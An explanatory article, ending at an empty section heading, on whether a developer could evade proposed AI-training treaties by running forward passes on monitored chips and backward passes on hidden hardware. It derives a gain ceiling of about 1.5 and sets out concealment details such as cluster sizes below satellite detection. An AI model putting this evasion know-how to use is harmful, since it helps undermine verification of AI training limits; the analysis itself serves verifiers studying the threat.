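# Backward passes on ungoverned processors: how much training an evader gains by keeping only forward passes on governed AI chips

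## Forward passes, backward passes and the rule an evader would try to get round

Offloading the backward pass is a possible way to get round rules that limit the training of large AI models. Training combines forward passes, which run data through the model to get an output, with backward passes, which work back from the error in that output to find how the model should change. Using a finished model takes only forward passes. Suppose a treaty lets the owners of monitored AI chips use models but forbids them to train large new ones. A developer trying to break the treaty (the evader) might run the forward passes on the monitored chips, where they would look much like permitted use, and the backward passes on unmonitored machines. The inspector or agency that checks compliance (the verifier) would want to know how much extra training this could yield.

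### One step of training

A neural network is a calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities, repeating the same kind of small step.

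Each training step starts with a forward pass over some text. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by its weights and applies a simple function, and the results, called activations, become the input of the next layer. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The computer compares these with the token that actually came next and calculates the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the right token a low probability. In the backward pass, the computer works from the loss back through the layers, last to first, to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. The weight update then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins with the new weights.

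A network with two weights shows how the forward and backward passes depend on each other. Suppose the input is 3, the first weight is 2 and the second weight is 0.5. The forward pass multiplies 3 by 2 to get an activation of 6, then multiplies 6 by 0.5 to get an output of 3. If the correct output is 5, the error is −2, and the loss, which is the error squared, is 4. The backward pass starts from the rate at which the loss changes with the output, which is twice the error, or −4. It multiplies −4 by the activation, 6, to get the second weight's gradient, −24. It also multiplies −4 by the second weight to get −2, then multiplies −2 by the input to get the first weight's gradient, −6. Subtracting a hundredth of each gradient from its weight changes the weights to 2.06 and 0.74, and the next forward pass gives an output of about 4.57 instead of 3.

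The backward pass reuses the 6 that the forward pass produced, and networks of any size reuse their activations in the same way. If an evader runs the two passes on separate sets of machines, the machines that compute the gradients must therefore receive the activations from the other set or repeat enough of the forward pass to recover them.

Real training repeats the step over very large amounts of text. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months to compute thousands or millions of gradient updates.

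Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes. To write an answer, a chatbot's computer runs a forward pass, picks the next token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it computes no loss or gradient, and the weights don't change. It can also discard most activations once the next layer has used them, apart from a store it keeps to speed up later tokens.

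### Rules that let chips run models but not train them

Most of this work happens on AI accelerators, processors for the large matrix multiplications that neural networks consist of. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of comparison. A governed chip, here, is an accelerator whose use someone monitors or restricts under a law, a licence or an agreement. Some already exist. According to *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance" (an official measure of chip speed) to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is the capacity of roughly 760 H100s. The requirement depends on who gets the computing power and how much they get, with an exemption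 for some recommender systems.

A rule based on what the chips compute would be different. The versions described below are proposals that no state has adopted.

The fullest of them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, is a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For models that already exist when the treaty starts, the ban on further training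 would begin at 10²³ FLOP. To make these rules enforceable, every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility under inspection. These limits are tight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Chips in the declared facilities could go on running existing models. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of the AI they already have, and they expect that letting countries keep using chips under supervision would give them a reason to join. They also think it is much easier to find out whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Their position rests on a judgement, dated August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence merely by running.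 They accept that if a model that was dangerous to use already existed, governments would have to control inference too. The premise now looks weaker. By June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which keeps the same division between inference on existing models and large-scale training, also contained a plan for automatically screening the content of inference, because a sufficiently capable model could itself carry out forbidden research.

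An earlier proposal builds the distinction into the connections between chips. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggested a "Fixed Set" in 2024. As Ansari (2026) describes it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip would exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, and slowly with everything else. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this should slow training more than inference, because separate groups of chips running inference need to send each other little more than tokens, while groups sharing a training run may have to exchange activations or gradients, which are far bulkier. Scher and colleagues also took up the idea and would let their treaty's technical body cap the bandwidth between chips, or the speed of the chips themselves, to tell inference from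 training. The approach is vulnerable to changes in training methods. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a much stricter option, an allow list. An international authority would certify particular jobs, such as inference with one named model on one type of server, and issue the code for them. Governed chips would run only that code. If the certificate covered the weights as well as the code, an evader could hardly use governed chips for the forward passes of training, because training changes the weights at every step.

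None of this is ready for use. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and Ansari finds that chips with built-in networking limits do not exist either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful, and lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things that verifiers can check now or in the near future. That seems plausible for a developer with nothing to hide, but a developer that offloads gradients would be harder to check, because its governed chips would all appear to be running inference.

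### What lies outside the rule

All of these schemes leave some hardware unmonitored. An ungoverned processor is any processor outside the monitoring, such as an undeclared accelerator, a graphics card in a gaming computer or an ordinary server CPU. Shavit's 2023 design, in which inspectors check records of the weights held in data-centre chips, deliberately excludes consumer devices because he considered policing people's own computers ethically unacceptable. He acknowledged that unmonitored hardware limits how small a training run his system can reliably detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers only accelerators and leaves to later research whether consumer graphics cards and CPUs could be used for violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats small secret data centres as a more likely hiding place than large ones, which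 governments would very probably know about.

A split run is a training run with its forward passes on governed chips and its backward passes on ungoverned processors. Splitting the run would give the evader no legal advantage. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights by gradients or other search methods, wherever its parts take place, so both the forward and backward passes would count towards the 10²⁴ FLOP. Their definition of a cluster also includes chips that work on one job over a network, and their definition of an AI chip can include hardware that someone has repurposed for AI. Under these definitions, the ungoverned processors in a split run should have been under inspection from the start.

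*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a verifier's task into checking that declared uses of chips are what their owners claim, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Splitting a training run makes both checks harder. The evader declares the forward passes on governed chips as inference and runs the backward passes on hidden hardware. Each half looks smaller than a whole training run would, which makes the split attractive to an evader hoping to go unnoticed.

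### The gain, and how to measure it

The evader's gain is the speed of a split run divided by the speed of the same training on the ungoverned processors alone. A gain of 1 means that the governed chips have added nothing. This ratio is a better measure of the threat than the amount of training work that could pass as inference on governed chips, which can be huge even when the gain is small. A forward pass contributes to training only if a backward pass follows it, and the backward passes have to wait for the ungoverned processors.

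Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. They calculate that sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty relies on the two-year run being, in their words, "somewhat impractical". A gain of 1.5 would shorten it to sixteen months. A gain of 10 would shorten it to about ten weeks, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would no longer make 10²⁴ FLOP impractical to reach.

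Measuring work in forward units makes the measure independent of model size. One forward unit is the number of operations in one forward pass over one token. G is the speed of the governed chips and U is the speed of the ungoverned processors, both in forward units per second. Both are sustained speeds, which can be well below the peak on the data sheet.

Suppose an evader's ungoverned processors manage 300 forward units per second (U = 300) and its governed chips are ten times as fast (G = 3,000). Training on one token takes one forward unit for the forward pass and roughly two more for the backward pass, so the ungoverned processors alone train on 100 tokens per second. If the governed chips do all the forward passes, the ungoverned processors need only two units per token and train on 150 tokens per second, a gain of 1.5. The governed chips then use 150 of their 3,000 units per second,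 a twentieth of their capacity. The combined speed of the governed and ungoverned hardware would be enough for 1,100 tokens per second, an elevenfold gain, but only if the governed chips did backward passes too. The example slightly overstates the evader's gain because it assumes that activations reach the ungoverned processors instantly and with no overhead.

To find out whether 1.5 is typical or the best an evader could hope for, a verifier first has to count the operations in each pass and check how firm the figure of two units is. That count sets a ceiling on the gain, however many governed chips there are. The ceiling then needs an allowance for activation recomputation, which means discarding activations and repeating part of the forward pass to recover them, because this changes the work on the ungoverned side. The type of training also matters, since some kinds consist largely of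 forward passes and the ceiling for ordinary training may not hold for them. The last step is to work out what a verifier could learn from a tally of the governed chips' operations, and whether a detector designed for ordinary training still works when the backward passes run elsewhere.

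## Counting the operations of each pass

The figure of two forward units for a backward pass comes from counting matrix multiplications, which account for nearly all the arithmetic in a language model. Most of the count follows from the count for a single layer.

### One layer

A standard layer computes Y = XW. X is a table of activations with one row for each token, W is the table of the layer's weights, and Y is the output before the layer applies its simple function. For a batch of m tokens, with a numbers representing each token on the way in and b numbers on the way out, X is m × a, W is a × b, and Y is m × b. Each of the mb entries of Y takes a multiplications and about as many additions, so the forward pass takes about 2mab FLOP. The layer has ab weights, so this is about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

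The backward pass through the layer starts from a table E, which has the same shape as Y and holds the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of Y. The computer has already calculated E from the later layers. It computes XᵀE, the gradient of the weights, to update W (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped). It also computes EWᵀ, the gradient of the layer's inputs, which becomes the E of the previous layer. Each product involves the same three dimensions as the forward pass and takes 2mab FLOP, so the backward pass takes 4mab FLOP, twice as many as the forward pass.

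The products take the same number of operations because each goes once through every combination of a token, an input and an output. Take one token and the weight w that connects an input x to an output y. The forward pass multiplies x by w and adds the result to y. The backward pass multiplies y's gradient by x and adds the result to w's gradient, then multiplies y's gradient by w and adds that to x's gradient. Each weight therefore takes 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models for Earth observation, gives the same derivation, with a total of 6n FLOP per token for a layer with n weights.

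Attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones, needs a separate check because some of its products contain no weights. The model multiplies a table of "queries" by a table of "keys" to score each pair of tokens, then multiplies the scores by a table of "values". All of these are activations, but the queries, keys and values come from earlier multiplications by weights, which need gradients. The backward pass must therefore find a gradient for both factors of each attention product, which again takes two products of the original size.

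*CWM* (2025), which describes an open language model for code, counts the FLOP used in attention. For a passage of S tokens, each represented by d numbers, each of the two attention products takes 2S²d FLOP forward and 4S²d backward, for a total of 12S²d. A token can only draw on tokens that come before it, so half of the scores are unnecessary and the total falls to 6S²d. The saving applies to both passes, so the backward pass still takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass.

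### Six operations per weight per token

The rule for training compute is 6 FLOP per weight per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights, the forward pass takes 140 billion FLOP per token and the backward pass 280 billion, for a total of 420 billion. One forward unit for this model is 140 billion FLOP, so ungoverned processors that perform 300 forward units per second, as in the earlier example, would have to sustain 42 trillion FLOP per second. Training the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins, and a third of that would be forward passes.

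*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the equivalent rule of multiplying the forward pass's operations by three. It describes the rule as a heuristic that can be inaccurate for particular designs.

The 6-FLOP rule mainly leaves out the attention products, which grow with the length of the passage and not with the number of weights. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the FLOP in a transformer, the design behind most language models. In each layer's forward pass, the weights take 24h² FLOP per token and the attention products take 4sh, where s is the length of the passage and h is the number of values representing each token. When h and s are both 8,192, attention adds a sixth to the FLOP count, or a twelfth if the software skips the unnecessary attention scores.

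*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) follows an earlier convention and ignores attention whenever h is more than a twelfth of s. This threshold is lenient, because in a standard transformer the attention products take as many operations as all the weight products when h = s/12. For a model trained on very long passages, a verifier who applied the 6-FLOP rule could miss half of the computation. B would still be 2, since the backward pass through attention also takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

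In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The rule then applies only to the weights that are active for a token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, already used this method. Its table of training compute has a column for the fraction of weights active for each token, which is one half for T5, an earlier model with separate parts for reading and writing.

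Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 600 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them for any one token. Its forward pass takes 80 billion FLOP per token and its backward pass 160 billion, for a total of 240 billion. Multiplying all 600 billion weights by six would overstate the total fifteenfold. The backward pass still takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, because it goes through the same experts.

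### Why the ratio does not grow with the model

The backward pass finds the gradient for all 70 billion weights in only as many operations as two forward passes because it shares work between weights. A weight affects the loss only through the output of its layer, so the computer can calculate E once and use it for every weight in the layer. The simplest method, changing one weight slightly and running the model again to see how the loss changes, would take 70 billion forward passes, plus one for comparison.

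The backward pass of a neural network is one application of reverse-mode differentiation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, found that people in several fields had come up with the method independently since the 1960s, among them Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who used it in 1970 to study rounding errors. The cheap gradient principle is the claim that computing a function's gradient takes only a small multiple of the operations needed to compute the function, however many inputs the function has.

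*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the conditions under which computing a function and its whole gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the operations needed for the function alone. The program must use a fixed list of elementary operations, and finding the derivatives of each operation must take no more than a fixed number of steps. The constant is then the same for every program built from that list. The bound fails if one of the "elementary" operations is really a call to an outside software package. Neural networks easily meet the conditions, but computing the gradient this way requires memory to hold the intermediate values.

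*The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (Baur and Strassen, 1983) proves a limit on the number of operations needed to compute a function and all its partial derivatives. Suppose a program computes the function with A additions and subtractions, S multiplications by fixed numbers, and M other multiplications and divisions. The function and its partial derivatives together then take at most 2A + M additions and subtractions, 2S multiplications by fixed numbers, and 3M other multiplications and divisions. This is at most four times as many operations as the function alone takes, or three times as many if only multiplications and divisions are counted.

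The formula reproduces the 6-FLOP rule. A network with n weights takes about n multiplications and n additions per token in the forward pass. Training needs gradients for the weights, so they count as variables, which makes A and M both equal to n and S zero. The formula then gives 3n additions and 3n multiplications, a total of 6n against 2n for the forward pass. The total would reach the limit of four times the forward pass only if a program consisted almost entirely of multiplications. A matrix product has one addition for every multiplication, which lowers the total to three times the forward pass and B to 2.

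*On Automatic Differentiation and Algorithmic Linearization* (Griewank, 2014) gives a different constant, about five. Griewank takes multiplication as the worst case, since reversing one multiplication takes two multiplications and two additions, and assumes that every operation takes as many operations to reverse, which he describes as conservative. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also gives five, for programs of additions and multiplications.

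The usual source is a 2008 book by Griewank and Walther, but papers cite it for different figures. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) cites it for a limit of four, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) for a constant that is always below six and typically between two and three. Much of the variation comes from which operations each author counts. For instance, Gasnikov and colleagues warn that Baur and Strassen's constant of three can't be compared with one that covers all operations.

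These results are all weak for a verifier because they give only upper bounds on the number of operations needed to compute the gradient. An evader wants the backward pass to take few operations, and the cheap gradient principle does not rule out a B below 2.

### When the ratio is not two

In a 2021 analysis that Epoch AI publishes, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found that the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations ranges from 1:1 to 3:1 and is typically 2:1.

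The low end comes from the first layer of a network, where the computer can skip EWᵀ because no earlier layer needs a gradient. The two-weight network described earlier takes two multiplications forward and three backward, since the first weight needs only its own gradient, so its ratio is 1.5. In a network of equal layers, the ratio is 2 minus one over the number of layers, or about 1.99 for 80 layers. Language models rarely get even this small reduction, because their first step looks up a trained list of numbers for each token, and those numbers need gradients too.

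If the weight update counts as part of the backward pass, small batches raise the ratio, because the computer updates the weights once per batch, whatever the batch's size. Plain gradient descent, as in the two-weight example, takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, the same as a forward pass over one example in an ordinary layer. With one example per update, the ratio for every layer after the first is 3:1. Adam, a more elaborate update method, takes about 18 FLOP per weight by Epoch AI's count, which would make the ratio 11:1 for a batch of one token. In large-batch training, the update (or optimizer step) is a tiny share of the FLOP. With a million tokens per batch, Adam adds less than 0.00001 to the ratio.

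Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so the update takes a negligible number of operations compared with the forward pass, even for a single image. One of the networks that Hobbhahn and Sevilla tested starts with a convolutional layer of 4,704 weights. The layer applies them at 12,544 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so its forward pass takes about 12,500 times as many operations as its update.

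They also built two small networks to show the extremes. One had more than 99 per cent of its weights in the first layer, and its ratio approached 1:1 as the batch grew. The other had a single input and large later layers, and its ratio fell from close to 3:1 with very small batches to 2:1 with large ones.

Hobbhahn had already tried to measure the ratio in full-sized networks. He ran 13 image-classification networks on a Tesla P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, through Google's Colab service, and recorded the operations with Nvidia's profiling software. The ratios were mostly around 2:1, but the software missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, including one in the network VGG13 that it counted 16 times. Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but couldn't restore the missing operations. The ratios for MobileNet and EfficientNet, two networks built for efficiency, were far from 2:1, which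 he attributed to the software miscounting an unusual type of layer. He also said he had never estimated FLOP before.

These measurements are now of historical interest, since they cover no language models and the chip is several generations old. The derivation is better evidence that B is 2, because anyone can check it. The papers that still use 6 FLOP per weight add little support, because they repeat the same count without testing it.

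### Frozen weights and low-rank adaptation

The exceptions most useful to an evader arise in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Developers often freeze most of the weights, leaving them unchanged. A frozen layer needs no weight gradient, so the computer can skip XᵀE. It still has to calculate EWᵀ if an earlier layer is learning, and the ratio for the frozen layer is then 1:1. Baur and Strassen's formula gives the same ratio. A frozen weight is a constant, so the layer's n multiplications count towards S instead of M. The total for both passes drops from 6n to 4n, of which the forward pass takes 2n.

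The backward pass can stop before it reaches a frozen layer if no earlier layer is being trained, so the ratio for that layer is zero. If a developer trains only the last tenth of a model's layers, B is about 0.2.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a model that leaves its original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable bypass, made of two thin matrices, to each layer. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA of rank 16 adds one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, about 131,000 weights in all. The ratio of backward to forward operations is 1:1 for the original matrix and 2:1 for the bypass, but the bypass is so small that the ratio for the whole layer is 1.01:1.

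For the dense model with 70 billion weights, and a bypass of the same relative size in every layer, the counts in billions of FLOP per token are:

| What the developer trains | Forward | Backward | Total | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 | 280 | 420 | 2 |
| A LoRA of rank 16 | 141 | 142 | 283 | 1.01 |
| Only the last tenth of the layers | 140 | 28 | 168 | 0.2 |

LoRA halves the work an evader must do on ungoverned processors, and training only the last layers cuts it by nine-tenths. Both methods depend on the frozen weights already being useful, so they work much better for adapting an existing model than for creating a new one. They are therefore a bigger problem for a limit on further training of existing models, such as the draft treaty's 10²³ FLOP, than for a ban on large new models. Methods that train with forward passes alone would cut the ungoverned work even more.

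### Operations, chip time and energy

B is a ratio of operations, but an evader has to wait for processors to finish, and a verifier may know only how long chips ran or how much electricity they used. The ratios of time and energy between backward and forward passes can differ from B. The time a pass takes is its FLOP divided by the speed the processor actually reaches, which often depends on how quickly data arrive from memory. If a processor runs forward passes at half its peak speed and backward passes at two-fifths, a backward pass with twice the FLOP of a forward pass takes two and a half times as long.

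For ordinary networks, the backward-to-forward ratio in time can be close to the ratio in FLOP. *Kitsune* (2025), a proposal for running neural networks more efficiently on graphics chips (GPUs), reports that backward passes take about twice as long as forward passes. Individual operations are less predictable. *Chopper* (2025), a tool for analysing how GPUs spend their time in language-model training, found that the backward step of attention took less time on two passages at once than on one, although it performed more FLOP. The paper attributes this to a poorly optimised routine for single passages.

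*FlashKAT* (2025) describes a much more extreme case in a transformer variant that learns some of the simple functions between its layers as well as its weights. One of these functions took 4.96 milliseconds in the forward pass and 1.03 seconds in the backward pass, about 208 times as long. The delay came from loading values from memory and storing gradients there, not from the arithmetic.

Energy is power multiplied by time, so the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass energy depends on the chip's power draw in each pass as well as how long each pass takes. *Tensor-Aware Energy Accounting* (2023) breaks down the energy use of BERT, an early Google language model, by individual matrix multiplication. Eight of the ten multiplications that used the most energy belonged to the backward pass, and power draw was much the same across them. When power draw is similar in both passes, a backward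 pass that takes twice as long as the forward pass uses about twice the energy.

A verifier couldn't safely infer a split run's energy use from a 2:1 FLOP ratio, because memory traffic and idle hardware also use energy. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) models the energy of a training step as the sum of computation, memory traffic and fixed overheads, but this sum doesn't fully explain the measurements when several chips share the work. A split run would share the work in an unusual way, which makes its energy use harder to predict.

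In the calculation of the gain, B remains a count of operations, and slow backward passes lower U, the sustained speed of the ungoverned processors. On consumer hardware, backward passes could take much longer than their operation count suggests. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a phone that trained a small add-on to a model with frozen weights. Computing the input gradients should have taken about as long as one forward pass, but it took as long as 3.4 to 3.6 because of a defect in the routine for multiplying by compressed weights. The phone also repeated forward computation to recover activations that it hadn't stored. Before the researchers repaired the defect, the backward pass took 78 per cent of each training step.

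The researchers then checked ten other software packages for running models, and nine lacked the routine the backward pass needed. An evader with enough skill could write the missing software. Until someone did, a verifier who estimated U from how fast such hardware runs a chatbot would overestimate how fast it could compute gradients.

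## The most an evader can gain in ordinary pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An evader's gain is easiest to calculate by assuming that activations and updated weights move instantly between the governed chips and the ungoverned processors. Real transfers take time, so this assumption favours the evader.

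### Deriving the ceiling

Training on one token takes one forward unit for the forward pass and B forward units for the backward pass. Ungoverned processors that perform U units per second therefore train on U/(1 + B) tokens per second on their own. In a split run they do only the backward passes and can handle U/B tokens per second. The governed chips supply up to G forward passes per second. Each token needs both passes, so the split run trains on the smaller of G and U/B tokens per second.

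If the governed chips can keep up, the gain is

(U/B) ÷ (U/(1 + B)) = (1 + B)/B.

U cancels out, so the ceiling is the same for a large hidden cluster and a small one. Pretraining updates all the weights in large batches, which makes B very nearly 2 and the ceiling 1.5. If B were 1, as it nearly is when a developer trains a LoRA on frozen weights, the ceiling would be 2. If B were 3, the highest ratio that Hobbhahn and Sevilla found, it would be about 1.33. A backward pass that takes more compute relative to the forward pass lowers the ceiling because the governed chips then do a smaller share of the work.

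More governed chips don't raise the ceiling once G exceeds U/B. In the earlier example U was 300, so the ungoverned processors could do the backward passes for 150 tokens per second. An evader whose governed chips had a speed of 3,000 or 3 million would train no faster than one whose chips had a speed of 150. The extra chips could run forward passes on more tokens, but no ungoverned processor would be free to compute the gradients. Storing the activations for later wouldn't help, because the weights would have changed by the time the ungoverned processors caught up.

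With few governed chips, a strict split is slower than using the ungoverned processors alone. If G is 60, for example, the split trains on 60 tokens per second instead of 100. But the ungoverned processors would have time to spare, which they could use for forward passes of their own. All the hardware would then be busy, and the run would train on (U + G)/(1 + B) tokens per second, which is 120. The gain therefore rises linearly from 1, with no governed chips, to 1.5, when the governed chips are half as fast as the ungoverned processors, and stays flat after that.

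By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. The forward pass is a third of the operations in pretraining, so removing it leaves two thirds of the work. The tests in *Kitsune* showed the same limit on an ordinary GPU. Its method sped up training by 1.1 to 2.2 times, and one recommendation model benefited less because the method couldn't speed up a slow part of the backward pass.

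### Training with 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the hardware

Suppose a developer's hardware performs 100 forward units per second, 95 of them on governed chips and 5 on ungoverned processors. If the developer trained openly on all of it, it would train on about 33 tokens per second. Using only the ungoverned processors, it would train on 1.67, which is 20 times slower. If the governed chips ran the forward passes and the ungoverned processors ran the backward passes, it would train on 2.5, which is 13.3 times slower than open training. A training run that took three months in the open would take five years on the ungoverned processors alone, or three years and four months with the passes split.

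The forward passes would use 2.5 of the governed chips' 95 units of capacity, or 2.6 per cent. The other 97 per cent could serve customers, but the evader could not use any of it to speed up pretraining.

If only 0.1 per cent of the hardware were ungoverned, training on it alone would be 1,000 times slower than training on all the hardware, and a split run would be 667 times slower. The three-month run would take 250 years on the ungoverned hardware alone and 167 years if split. The split run's forward passes would use about 0.05 per cent of the governed capacity.

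These slowdowns are somewhat exaggerated, because developers rarely devote every chip to one run. If the open run would have used a fifth of the developer's hardware, a run using only 5 per cent of the total would be four times slower than the open run, and a split run would be 2.7 times slower. The split run would still be 1.5 times as fast as using the 5 per cent alone.

### How much hardware might stay ungoverned

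*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay about checking that chips run only inference, uses the figure of 5 per cent as an illustration of what a developer might conceal in secret data centres. In support, it cites a median error of 15 per cent in intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets such as tanks and warheads. The writer expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that anyone could tell whether the Chinese government had diverted 5 per cent of China's computing power.

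The figure of 0.1 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published Plan A, a scenario for joint American and Chinese control of AI, in July 2026. The group estimated with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power if it began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the rules competently. The 0.1 per cent figure is therefore the optimistic end of the range. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the group expects inspectors to miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips. All of these numbers are forecasts, because no government has tried such a search.

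Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export rules. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000. Smuggling is only a loose guide to evasion under a treaty, since a government that joined one would have to declare smuggled chips along with its others, but it shows that large numbers of chips can get past a determined enforcer.

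*How to Catch a GPU* uses production records to put a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The paper suggests that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for, and it takes that number as the limit. The true hidden stock is probably much smaller, because a chip with no known owner may belong to a small company.

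The essay's 5 per cent is a share of one developer's or one country's hardware, while the AI Futures Project's range is a share of the world's. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) was about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's, so China had about 9 per cent of the world's computing power. On those figures, 5 per cent of China's hardware is about 0.45 per cent of the world's, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. The full range is equal to between 1 and 16 per cent of China's hardware. A verifier told that only a fraction of a per cent of the world's chips are missing should ask what share of the suspected country's chips that is.

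The slowdowns for each share, compared with open training on all the hardware in question, are:

| Ungoverned share | Source | Ungoverned processors alone | Split run | Governed capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 20 times slower | 13.3 times slower | 2.6% |
| 3% | Epoch AI, smuggling to 2025 | 33 times slower | 22 times slower | 1.5% |
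| 1.5% | Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | 67 times slower | 44 times slower | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | AI Futures Project, optimistic end | 1,000 times slower | 667 times slower | 0.05% |

### What the evader must still hide

Moving the forward passes to governed chips leaves two thirds of the operations on ungoverned processors, or about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Those processors also need a complete, current copy of the weights, because each layer's backward pass multiplies by them.

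The dense model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit arithmetic. The gradients take up another 140, and the two running averages that Adam keeps per weight take up 280. The total is 560 gigabytes, the memory of seven H100s, not counting activations.

The ungoverned machines must also be networked. Each machine, or group of machines, computes gradients on a different part of the batch, and they must combine the results before updating the weights, or their copies of the model will diverge. A full gradient for the 70-billion-weight model is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 45 seconds to cross a link of 25 gigabits per second. Splitting the run between governed and ungoverned chips does not make the gradient smaller. Developers can combine results less often, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites work at Google that did so about 2,000 times less often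 with little loss of quality, but that would help an evader just as much without any governed chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty described earlier, has studied hidden networks of this kind. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who splits thousands of GPUs into small groups, each below the sixteen-H100 limit, and trains over the internet. The paper proposes that the treaty also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. In MIRI's simulation, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it.

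A split run could train at the same speed with a third fewer ungoverned processors, so a network of 30,000 sites could shrink to 20,000. The evader would still need the technicians, the secret purchases and the links between sites. It would also have to connect the hidden network to a declared data centre, where inspectors are already looking. According to MIRI, inspecting one site may reveal evidence of the others, although an evader can make that difficult.

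The saving could matter more for a single large site. *How to Catch a GPU* says that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. At 1,000 H100s, the coolers look like those on hospitals and hotels. A split run would let an evader replace a site of 15,000 H100s with one of 10,000, which is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. A site of 50,000 would shrink to about 33,000 and remain conspicuous unless the evader disguised it. *How to Catch a GPU* says that deliberate concealment makes it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though it considers the larger size difficult to hide.

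### Accelerators and server CPUs

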